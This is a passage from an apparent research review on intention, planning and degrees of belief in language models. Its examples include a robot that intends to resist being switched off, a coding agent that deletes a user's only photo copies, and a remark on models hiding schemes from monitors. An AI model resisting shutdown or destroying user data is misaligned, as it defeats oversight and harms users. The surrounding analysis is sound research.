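- E_π is the average over all settings, weighted by their probabilities, when the agent follows π. E_π′ is the same average for π′.
- Y is the set of variables whose outcomes we guarantee. It must include O, the variables we are asking about.
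- W lists the settings in which the guarantee applies, separately for each variable in Y.
- Y_π | W means that in the listed settings, each variable in Y takes the value it would have had under π. In other settings it responds to π′ as usual.

An agent intentionally causes the outcome of O in a setting *e* if the inequality holds for some choice of Y, W and π′, the settings listed for O include *e*, and the inequality would fail if we removed anything from Y or W. In the arson case, π is burning the garage, π′ is leaving it alone, and Y contains only the payment. The left side of the inequality is 8 and the right side is 10.

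The result depends on which alternatives are in the reference set. If Bob could commit another fraud that was also worth 8, we would learn nothing from comparing the fire with that fraud, because the inequality would hold without any guarantee. The alternative also has to be fine-grained enough. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, must get beans, operate an espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off too early. To see that the robot intends to get the beans, we compare its policy with one that skips only that step. If the beans were certain to be there, skipping the step would be just as good. By the same reasoning, the robot intends to resist being switched off, even though this is only a means to the coffee.

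The diagram normally represents the world as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues use a well-known philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis believes the pedestrian and his uncle are two different people, so he doesn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

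### What Ward and colleagues prove

If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. Roughly, the outcome would not have happened without the decision. This follows because the definition requires a list of settings from which none can be removed. If the outcome would also have happened in setting *e* under the alternative policy, guaranteeing it there would change nothing, so *e* could be removed. Agents therefore can't intentionally cause what they believe they can't influence. The agent's model may be wrong, so someone who dances to bring rain can meet the definition, since the dance causes the rain in that person's model.

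Intention also has the same graphical criteria as the *instrumental control incentive*, a formal version of an instrumental goal that Everitt and colleagues defined in 2021. An agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. In the original arson case, arrows lead from the fire to the payment and from the payment to Bob's utility. Another arrow leads from the fire to the car, but none leads from the car to Bob's utility. For any diagram with such a chain, the agent intends the outcome under some rules and probabilities, so the diagram can rule out an intention but can't establish one. The two concepts differ because the incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable, while intention concerns why the agent chose its policy.

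We usually don't know a language model's utilities or its picture of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that this definition matches the subjective one under two assumptions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility no matter how anyone changes its environment. It must also keep its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

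The proof relies on a guarantee leaving the value of the original policy unchanged, since it fixes outcomes at the values they would have had under that policy. If an optimal agent then switches, the alternative must have become at least as good, as the inequality requires. The assumption about strict preference deals with ties. If Bob lost nothing by starting the fire, guaranteeing the payment would make both options worth 10, and an optimal Bob might still burn the garage, so his behaviour wouldn't reveal that he intended to get the payment.

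The theorem covers only robustly optimal agents, and no language model is robustly optimal. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 came close enough for the test to be informative, and a later section describes their trials on it and on game-playing agents. They also accept that the behavioural definition applies to a very broad range of systems. McCarthy's thermostat seems to qualify, because it turns off the furnace if someone warms the room by other means. Ward and colleagues reply that the definition becomes more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent, so a single test result should count for more when the system also behaves sensibly in many other situations.

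### Outcomes that the agent can't influence, and harms that it foresees

Ward and colleagues built on a definition that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. Under that definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the relevant variable, the outcome is possible under its policy, and no other possible outcome is better for the agent.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives the wrong result for a recommendation algorithm that shows addictive videos to maximise watch time. Suppose users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its highest reward, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. The definition implies that the algorithm intends to bring about watching only when the user is asleep, because that is the best outcome, even though it chose the videos to keep awake users watching. Ward and colleagues'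 definition gets both cases right. It implies that the algorithm intends awake users to watch, because other videos would do just as well if those users were certain to watch anyway. It also implies that the algorithm doesn't intend to bring about watching when the user is asleep, because the choice of video then makes no difference.

In legal terms, Ward and colleagues' definition covers *direct intent*, which requires that the agent want the outcome as an end or as a means. It leaves out *indirect intent*, which extends to side effects that the agent is almost certain its plan will have. In an example they take from Hal Ashton, someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. The bomber intends to destroy the plane, because the payment depends on it. The bomber doesn't directly intend to kill the passengers, because the bomber would still have a reason to plant the bomb if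 their deaths were guaranteed in some other way. On Ashton's account, the bomber indirectly intends murder.

The narrower concept is worth keeping. Rao and Georgeff wanted their logic to allow for a patient who believes that having a tooth filled always hurts, and who intends to have the filling without intending to be in pain. Distinguishing what the patient intends from what he merely expects also helps to predict behaviour, because he will accept an anaesthetic, while someone who intended to be in pain would refuse it.

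However, the absence of direct intent is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose a coding agent deletes a user's photographs to free up disk space, knowing there is no other copy. Space elsewhere would have served its goal equally well, so it didn't intend the loss. The user would still want to know that the agent foresaw it. To find that out, a tester would need evidence about the agent's beliefs as well as its reasons. The difference between intending and foreseeing an outcome will also matter for definitions of deception, many of which require an intention to mislead.

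### Intentions as states inside the model

Williams looks for representations inside language models that resemble human intentions, using five properties from the philosophical literature. Three of them raise most of the difficulties. An intention has a *directive function*, meaning that it pushes the system to bring something about. It contributes to *planning* by prompting the system to find means and by ruling out conflicting intentions. It involves *commitment*, since it settles on one option and resists reconsideration. Williams relies heavily on Bratman for planning and commitment. Human intentions also vary in how far ahead they reach, from clicking one's fingers now to retiring in one's sixties, and in how abstract they are, from a precise dance movement to getting a well-paid job.

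One candidate is the *function vector*. Given the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model will usually continue with "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found a pattern in the activations that plays a large part in producing opposites, and other patterns for tasks such as translating into Spanish. When they inserted the pattern for opposites while a model was processing just the word "common", the model produced "rare". The other candidate is a feature for the word "rabbit". Researchers at Anthropic found this feature in Claude before the model had written the second line of a couplet. It made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and influenced the words leading up to it. A later section covers the experiment. The rabbit feature is the stronger candidate for planning, because the work on function vectors didn't examine how different task representations affect each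 other.

Both candidates appear to be directive, but Williams has two doubts. The first is that a model produces no text while it processes a prompt, so a representation active at that stage may only describe the prompt. The second applies if a state's function depends on what training selected it for. During pretraining, a model predicts existing text and writes nothing itself, so pretraining may not have selected any state for directing behaviour. The case for such functions is stronger in models also trained on their own replies.

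The resemblance to human intention is weakest in commitment. A person can want to spend the same holiday in Denmark and in Thailand but can't sensibly intend both. When Claude reached the end of the first line of a couplet, features for other rhymes such as "habit" were active alongside "rabbit", and all of them seemed to influence what followed. Williams concludes that the model is biased towards one ending without having settled on it, and notes that repeated runs could end the couplet differently.

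The variation between runs is weak evidence against commitment, because it may only reflect the random sampling of tokens. A person who chose a holiday on ten different mornings might not choose the same place each time either. It matters more whether the model settles on an ending within a single run. Few endings other than "rabbit" make sense after "His hunger was like a starving". Either an internal state had settled the ending by then, or the preceding words had left little choice. Only interventions partway through the line could distinguish these explanations.

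Williams concludes, in the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, that models have representations that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from them in important ones. Some philosophers expected less resemblance. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) held that models probably lack lasting intentions with other intentions nested inside them. For example, a lecturer's intention to teach students something contains the intention to explain a particular objection. Coding agents have since made this view harder to defend, at least for behaviour within one session.

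*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that identifying an internal state as a belief, desire or intention by the functions it performs is too fragile without evidence from behaviour. Internal and behavioural tests can give different results. An agent might stop acting whenever someone guarantees an outcome, and so pass Ward and colleagues' test, without having any single state that represents the outcome throughout. A "rabbit" feature could direct a model's writing without showing why the model aimed for a rhyme.

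### Whether the causal definition captures commitment

Ward and colleagues say their definition captures commitment because it concerns the agent's choice of a whole policy, which fixes its future decisions as well as its present one. But this makes commitment too easy. Suppose two assistants each agree to book a flight. One returns to the task if the user changes the subject, and the other abandons it if the user mentions the weather. Both follow fixed policies. In settings where the weather never comes up, both book the flight, and both would stop if they learned that the user already had a ticket. The definition therefore gives them the same intention in those settings, although only the first is committed in Bratman's sense. A language model's weights fix its probabilities for every possible text, so by this standard any model is committed to all its future behaviour, even when it abandons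 a task.

Bratman's account of intention is also in tension with robust optimality. Suppose an agent is walking to a bookshop, where buying a book is worth 8 to it, and passes a stall where buying the same book would be worth 8.1. Bratman's agent may well ignore the stall, because it has a plan and doesn't reconsider over small differences, whereas a robustly optimal agent would switch. If stopping to compare the two options lowers utility by 0.5, ignoring the stall becomes the better policy, so including this loss in the agent's utility can reconcile the two accounts. But the theorem that connects behaviour to intention then applies only if the tester's model includes the loss too.

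Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from intentions for the future. They restrict their formal work to a single decision and leave sequences of decisions for later. Their test covers one part of Cohen and Levesque's definition, that an agent gives up a goal once it believes it has achieved it. It doesn't check the other part, that the agent keeps the goal until it believes it has achieved it or that success is impossible. To check that, a tester would have to interrupt the agent partway through a task, for example by changing the subject, making its first attempt fail or offering it a slightly better option, and see whether it carries on.

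## Definitions of planning, and what solving planning problems shows

An agent that intends to read a book still has to work out how to get it. AI researchers call this planning, and they defined it precisely decades before anyone asked whether language models could do it. In the simplest version, which Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) use in *PlanBench*, a problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, facts that it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, with each action's preconditions holding when the agent takes it.

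PlanBench is a collection of planning problems for language models. Many come from Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can put down only a block it is holding. Afterwards the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand is empty.

In one problem, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. Four actions are enough: lift yellow off orange, put it on the table, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4's plan had six because it also took red off blue and put it on the table. The plan still counted as correct because it reached the goal. PlanBench tests separately for *optimal* plans, which reach the goal at the lowest possible cost.

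### Planning tests for language models

A language model might do well at Blocksworld because its training data contained many similar puzzles. PlanBench therefore includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", and "is on top of" becomes "craves". The new names make no difference to a conventional planning program, which ignores what names mean.

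Replacing the ordinary terms in a planning problem with strange ones greatly lowered the scores of 2024 language models. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave models 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best conventional language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them in the ordinary wording, but no conventional model solved even 5% in the strange "Mystery" wording. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the strange terms back into blocks, GPT-4 solved only 10%.

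*NATURAL PLAN* (2024) sets problems about trips, meetings and calendars in everyday language. Its trip problems have enough constraints that only one itinerary works. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this kind. A traveller has 14 days to spend four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, and has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities, so London must come in the middle, and the friend's dates put Bucharest last. The stays add up to 16 days, so each of the two flight days has to count for both cities. The traveller is in Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, in London on days 7 to 10, and in Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

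Hendrycks and colleagues propose a score for general intelligence on which 100% means matching a well-educated adult. Planning contributes one percentage point, which a model can earn only by scoring at least 90% on both Natural Plan and PlanBench's Blocksworld. GPT-5 earned the point, but GPT-4 didn't.

### The sceptical case

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models can't plan on their own and instead do *approximate retrieval*, producing something that resembles plans in the training data. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans in their tests ran without errors and reached the goal, and renaming the actions and objects lowered that share further.

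Kambhampati and colleagues also gave a conceptual argument. A hard problem should take longer to solve than an easy one, but a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token. Asked whether a theorem follows from some premises, it will say "yes" or "no" equally quickly however hard the proof is. A model that writes a chain of thought can spend more computation on harder problems by writing more. They respond in a footnote that this changes the original prompt. That seems fair if we are asking what a model can do in a single token, but it doesn't show that the model can't plan when it writes a chain of thought.

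They also claim that models can't check their own plans. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. It did worse when it criticised and revised its answers than when it kept its first answers, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues think many people mistake knowledge about planning for the ability to plan. A model can list what people usually arrange for a wedding. Someone who has to carry out the plan also needs to know that one step won't make another impossible, which is the hard part. They recommend letting a model suggest plans and having separate programs check them, an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo.

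OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out in September 2024, was the first model to do much better. Valmeekam and two colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of the Mystery ones, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. However, it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 actions. When they altered 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal, the model recognised 27 as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, while a conventional planner called Fast Downward solved all the standard ones on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

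### Which sceptical claims survive

Newer models have overtaken most of these results. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many problems each system solved. Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planner that won part of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

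| System | Ordinary names | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names. For example, it identified the box-pushing game Sokoban from the structure of its rules. It never recognised the other four domains. With the random names, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, out of 104 in the recognised domains and 141 in the others. If recognition explained its success, it should have done much worse in the domains it never recognised.

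PlanBench has become easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, working without a conventional planner, solved about 97% of problems from four PlanBench datasets, including Mystery Blocksworld.

Language models can therefore now produce working plans, even for problems that use unfamiliar names. Familiar names still help, though much less for the best model than for the others. The claim about constant computation per token still holds for a single pass through a model's layers. The claim about self-checking rests on evidence from GPT-4, and high scores on planning problems don't test it separately.

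The objection about guarantees still fully holds for language models on their own. A conventional planner returns only valid plans, while a language model may return a wrong one without warning. Adding a program that checks the plans fixes this. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), adding one to o1 models guaranteed that the combined system's plans were correct and also raised its score. Energy use is also still a serious objection, since Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners they now rival.

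Planning ability is also uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in a domain about using spanners, but only 16 of 45 in one about directing rovers. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of the rover problems. On the spatial problems of *MindTopo* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 82% of the easy planning episodes, compared with nearly 100% for humans, and in only 18% of the hard ones.

### Why a correct plan doesn't show how a model found it

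Suppose three programs each print the same four-action plan for putting the orange block on the red one. The first has stored the answer. The second tries sequences of actions until it finds one that reaches the goal. The third follows a recipe of clearing the blocks it needs and then building the tower from the bottom up. A checker that tests only the plan would mark all three correct.

Solving new problems with hundreds of blocks is strong evidence that a model isn't recalling stored answers, because no training text would have contained them. It is harder to tell whether the model is searching or following a recipe, but its mistakes and wasted steps can help. GPT-4's six-action plan looks like the result of a cruder recipe that puts every block on the table before building anything. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often described the same strategy in its reasoning. The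 amount a model writes is also a clue. The length of o1-preview's hidden reasoning didn't track the number of states a search program would have to examine.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) looked at this more closely with Gemini 3 Pro in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. One of their problems has 50 blocks, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks lie on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16. Each of these ten takes two actions to remove, and moving block 3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 actions. When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per action in the shortest plan, across problems of very different sizes. That would be about 1,000 tokens for this 50-block problem. Summaries of its reasoning also listed the blocks above each target in order.

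Bohnet and colleagues conclude that Gemini works through the problem step by step. The steady ratio is evidence against trial and error, which would take much more work as problems grew. But they acknowledge that it doesn't show whether Gemini keeps track of what is true after each action or just repeats a familiar pattern. The results on a harder variant suggest that Gemini relies on a recipe of clearing and stacking the blocks it needs one at a time. In that variant, two of those blocks were in the same tower, and the recipe no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but it found a shortest plan for only 10%, down from 21%.

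They also consider whether the model's activations place blocks from the same tower close together, which would help it find the right tower in a shuffled list of facts. They couldn't test this because they had no access to Gemini's activations.

### Definitions of latent planning

In these tests, the newer models could write out their reasoning before answering. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning *explicit* when the plan is in a model's output and *implicit* when it is only in the activations. Implicit planning is the same as latent planning. Kambhampati and colleagues' argument about constant computation applies more naturally to implicit planning, because the model can't write anything down. Maar and colleagues answer that models could still plan in simple, heuristic ways. People do this when they speak, although their general ability to plan is limited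 too.

Suppose a model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and continues with "an accountant". The choice of "an" over "a" depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet, since "bookkeeper" would need "a". Whether the model planned to write "accountant" depends on which definition of planning we use.

Maar and colleagues define forward planning as forming an early representation that encodes some property of a later goal word. Here, the representation would occur at "is" and encode "accountant", or perhaps only that the noun will start with a vowel. Backward planning is using this representation to choose the words in between, in this case "an". Planning is *successful* if the representation helps cause the goal word and if the words in between make that word more likely. A model can therefore plan unsuccessfully. If the representation of "accountant" led the model to write "an"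 but the model then wrote "auditor", it would have planned forward and backward but failed to carry out the plan.

Hanna and Ameisen include the causal requirement in their definition of forward planning. The state must represent a specific word or concept and cause the model to produce it at least two tokens later, as "accountant" comes two tokens after "is". For backward planning, the state must also cause the model to write a context that suits the goal word. They count a model as planning only if it meets both conditions, so the failed plan for "accountant" wouldn't qualify. This report uses "forward planning" in their stricter sense.

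Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, give a definition that software can apply to individual features. It has two parts:

- *Future-token encoding*: the feature's direction, passed through the last step that turns activations into token scores, puts the later word among the top few tokens.
- *Precursor influence*: subtracting a multiple of that direction at the earlier position (i) changes the next token, (ii) changes at least one token between the next token and the later word, and (iii) removes the later word from the output.

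In our example, the next token is "an" and the later word is "accountant". Suppose we subtract the "accountant" feature at "is" and the model writes "a bookkeeper". This satisfies (i) and (iii), but it can't satisfy (ii) because nothing comes between "an" and "accountant". Read literally, the definition excludes every case in which a model prepares only the word just before its goal.

Nainani and colleagues contrast planning with *improvisation*, in which a feature for the later word has an effect only immediately before the model writes that word. An improvising model would write "an" for some other reason, perhaps because "an" was a likely next word, and then write a noun that fits. They label a case "can't say" if the later word already appears in the prompt or if the intervention makes the output nonsensical. The encoding condition could miss some plans. For example, a feature representing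 an octopus whose top tokens were all English might fail the condition even if it led the model to write the Spanish word "pulpo".

Ma and Rui use two weaker concepts, defined for rhymes but easily applied to other cases. A position holds a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can read the later word from it much better than from other positions. It is a *causally active planning site* if replacing its activation with one from a run that leads to a different word shifts the model's output towards that word. To test the accountant example, we could patch in the activation from "Someone who keeps a company's books is" and see whether the model writes "bookkeeper".

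The table applies the definitions to three possible findings. In each case, assume that a probe can read "accountant" from the activation at "is" much better than from other positions.

| Effect of changing the activation at "is" | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | Nainani and colleagues | Ma and Rui |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forward planning, without success | No planning | No planning | Planning-compatible representation |
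| The noun changes but "an" stays | Forward planning only | Forward planning only | No planning | Causally active site |
| "An accountant" becomes "a bookkeeper" | Successful planning | Latent planning | Meets (i) and (iii) but not (ii) | Causally active site |

Two papers can therefore agree about what happens inside a model but disagree about whether it plans. Ma and Rui's causal test also can't separate the second finding from the third, because it measures only where the output ends up.

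### Two counterexamples

Hanna and Ameisen chose their conditions because some earlier studies treated decoding future words from a model's activations as evidence of planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict 8 and 10 from its activations when it has only reached 4. But the model can produce this sequence by adding 2 each time, without aiming at 10.

Requiring causal evidence isn't quite enough to exclude this example. If we changed the model's record of the current number from 4 to 14, every later number would change, so an early state does cause the later ones. The counting model fails because that state represents 4, not 10. To distinguish a model that only adds 2 from one that is aiming at 10, we could look for a separate state that represents 10 and change it alone. Only the second model would have such a state. It is therefore just as important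 to require that the state represent the goal as to require that it have effects.

The other counterexample is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already have a state for "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that state may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets the condition for forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the state probably plays no part in choosing that word. The model has just looked up the answer early. In the accountant example, by contrast, the model has to use the noun to choose the right article.

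The Austin state could still count as a causally active site under Ma and Rui's definition, since patching in a state from a sentence about France might well produce "Paris". But the state would fail Nainani and colleagues' test, because removing it leaves the next word unchanged.

### Whether preparing one word is planning

Choosing "an" before "accountant" may seem too small an achievement to count as planning, especially compared with solving problems with 477 blocks. One objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. It would then not be planning the noun, just as a person who starts to say "umbrella" isn't planning the last syllable. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose between "is" and "are" according to a number they have yet to write, as in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1". It is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1"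 as a word. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the single-word explanation fails in one of their tasks.

The example fits the classical definition. Writing "accountant" is an action whose precondition is that the last word was "an", and writing "an" is an action that makes this true. The goal is a grammatical sentence that names the right job. This plan has two actions, half as many as the plan for the orange block. We can't disqualify it for being short unless we also say that very easy Blocksworld problems require no planning.

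A better objection is that most of what makes planning difficult is missing. Nothing the model does for one part of the goal can undo another part, so the task has none of the interactions that Kambhampati and colleagues consider the hard part. The model also may not compare alternatives. A state for "accountant" could lead to "an" through a habit learned from millions of sentences, without any comparison with "bookkeeper". *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) looked for information about alternatives in models' activations. When the models had to find paths, they kept a good deal of information about other correct routes. In a task based on an artificial grammar, the early activations soon stopped being informative about later choices. Whether a model represents alternatives may therefore depend on the task as well as on the model.

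We could reserve the word "planning" for cases with alternatives and interacting steps, but that would exclude much of what psychologists call planning in human speech. It seems better to keep the broad definition and report how far ahead the model planned and how many of the words in between depended on the goal. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning several tokens ahead was rare even in their largest model. A model that can choose "a" or "an" to fit a later noun has shown very little of the ability it would need to hide a scheme from the people monitoring its output, which would involve many steps that could interfere with one another.

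## Predicting a model's choices from a single degree of belief

A large set of choices may show a good deal about what a model believes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on the interpretationist account of belief. They asked a model many questions about the same uncertain fact, used some of the answers to estimate a single degree of belief, and checked whether that number predicted the other answers.

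### Sixteen questions about one fact

The experiment covers three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the medical domain, the model reads the profile of a person from a US national health survey and judges whether that person has chronic kidney disease. One profile describes a 70-year-old man who reports no high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease. In the second domain, the model reads the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out which of the others are secretly werewolves. The model sees what one innocent player could see and judges whether another player is a werewolf. In the third domain, each case is a social-science experiment with two conditions, and the model forecasts whether the average response will be higher in Condition A than in Condition B.

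Smolin and Wilder put 16 separate prompts to the model about each case. Three ask how likely the event is, as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 ask for a decision. One simply asks, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 specify how cautious to be, using three framings at four levels each. At one of these levels, the three framings for a kidney patient are:

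- *Threshold*: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- *Costs*: missing a sick patient is four times as costly as screening a healthy one.
- *Bet*: accepting the bet gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

These all call for the same decision. Stating the costs and payoffs in the prompt also helps with the problem of Gene's umbrella, because it specifies the desire, provided that the model adopts that desire.

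### From a belief to a bet

Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is *p*. A bet that gains *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise has an expected value of *pr* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). If *p* is 0.25, a bet with *r* = 4 is worth taking, because the threshold is 0.2 and the expected gain is a quarter of a point. With *r* = 2, the threshold rises to 0.333 and the expected loss is a quarter of a point, so the model should decline.

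Real models are less exact, partly because of sampling. Smolin and Wilder therefore use a formula for the probability of each choice:

logit Pr(a_j = 1) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

- z is the degree of belief that they infer for the case, from 0 to 1.
- a_j = 1 means that on question j the model takes the action that suits the event being true, such as screening the patient or accepting the bet.
- logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)). It stretches probabilities onto a scale without ends, on which 0.5 becomes 0.
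- β_j, which must be positive, sets how sharply the choice depends on the belief.
- α_j sets the point at which the model switches from one choice to the other. It chooses each option half the time when logit(z) = −α_j/β_j, and the value of z at that point is its *fitted threshold*.

The table shows what the formula predicts for a model with a degree of belief of 0.25 whose fitted thresholds are exactly right. The two values of β are only illustrations.

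| Points gained if the event is true (r) | Threshold | Exact rule | Chance of accepting, β = 1 | Chance of accepting, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | Decline | 40% | 12% |
| 4 | 20% | Accept | 57% | 81% |
| 9 | 10% | Accept | 75% | over 99% |
| 19 | 5% | Accept | 86% | over 99% |

Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's answers to the prompt asking for a numerical probability scatter around z. This assumption puts z on the scale of a probability. Without it, z would only rank the cases from less to more likely.

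### Why the link has to be simple

If any rule could connect z to the answers, a single number could encode any behaviour. We could write a model's 13 decisions about a patient as a string of ones and zeros, such as 1011001110100, and put a point in front to make a binary fraction between 0 and 1. The rule for the fifth question would be to read the fifth digit. This number would reproduce every answer even if the model had answered at random, but it would be a record of the answers rather than a belief.

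Testing the predictions on answers that weren't used to estimate z would expose the coin-tosser, but not a model whose behaviour was regular and made no sense. For example, a model might screen the patients most likely to be ill but accept bets only on those least likely to be ill. An observer with a flexible enough rule could predict both kinds of choice from one number. Requiring β to be positive rules this out, because a higher degree of belief must then make every action that suits the event more likely. Smolin and Wilder took this requirement from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which proved that it holds for a broad class of roughly rational agents.

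Smolin and Wilder also tried two more flexible versions, one that allowed a bent curve for each question and one that gave each case two hidden numbers. Neither predicted choices noticeably better across nine models and three domains. If models had drawn on one opinion when betting and another when making medical decisions, the second number should have helped.

### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to most of the cases and kept a fifth of them, about 100 per domain, for the test. In each test case they estimated z from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the prediction ranks in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

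The nine models ranged from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in these models' answers. Weak models scored much lower, and scores generally rose with capability. When Smolin and Wilder plotted decisions against z, the weaker models became slightly more likely to act as z rose, while the strong ones came close to switching at a single threshold.

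Concordance ignores pairs in which the model gave the same answer twice, so it can't penalise a model that accepts every bet whatever it believes. The fitted thresholds reveal this kind of failure better.

A harder test used one formula for every framing:

logit Pr(a_j = 1) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ_j)]

Here τ_j is the threshold that the prompt states or implies, and α and β are the same for all questions. Smolin and Wilder could therefore fit the formula to two framings and predict choices in the third, or fit it to two domains and predict choices in the third. They also held out a framing and a domain together, for instance predicting bets about werewolves from decisions about patients and experiments in the threshold and cost framings. For the most capable models, ranking was still close to perfect and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. For weaker models,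 accuracy fell considerably.

This is strong evidence of the kind that interpretationism requires, because a predictor trained only on screening decisions would normally have no basis for predicting bets about werewolves. The result also resembles Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition, applied to behaviour instead of activations.

An observer can estimate a model's degree of belief without asking 16 questions. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted choices with over 90% of the above-chance accuracy achieved using all the other answers together. For weak models, the stated probability was much less predictive.

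### Framing effects

Weaker models often had different fitted thresholds for framings that should be equivalent. Many had a higher threshold for accepting a bet than for making the matching medical decision. Suppose a model has a degree of belief of 0.25 and a β of 5, but its fitted threshold for the bet with *r* = 4 is 0.4 instead of 0.2. It will accept the bet only about 3% of the time. An observer who knows the fitted threshold can predict this refusal from the same degree of belief, even though turning down a bet that is favourable at 25% seems to contradict the model's stated probability of 25%.

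Smolin and Wilder conclude that even less capable models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though these may not work as probabilities. They leave open whether the reluctance to bet is irrational, since a cautious person might share it. The framing effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plot.

The main test is rather lenient because it fits a separate threshold to each question. It checks whether a model orders the cases consistently, which a model can do without responding to the stated odds. Someone who relies on a model to act at 20% also needs the fitted thresholds to be right.

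### Branching from the same reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also examined whether the degree of belief belongs to the weights or to the instance. They gave 30 cases from each domain to Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 and sampled five pieces of reasoning about each case, without asking for a number. They then sampled five probability estimates from each piece of reasoning, for a total of 750 estimates per model and domain.

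Typically, about half of the variation among estimates for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the estimate. For example, the estimated probability that Jamie is a werewolf might be near 0.2 after one piece of reasoning and near 0.5 after another. In a second version, Smolin and Wilder asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning, but those that followed different reasoning usually still predicted one another to some extent.

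The belief therefore depends partly on the weights and the case, and partly on the instance's reasoning. A sceptic could fairly describe the mechanism as the model only reading its earlier words and answering in line with them, but people also act on conclusions they have written down. The experiment can't show whether the instance has a belief beyond what is in the text.

### Confidence that doesn't match action

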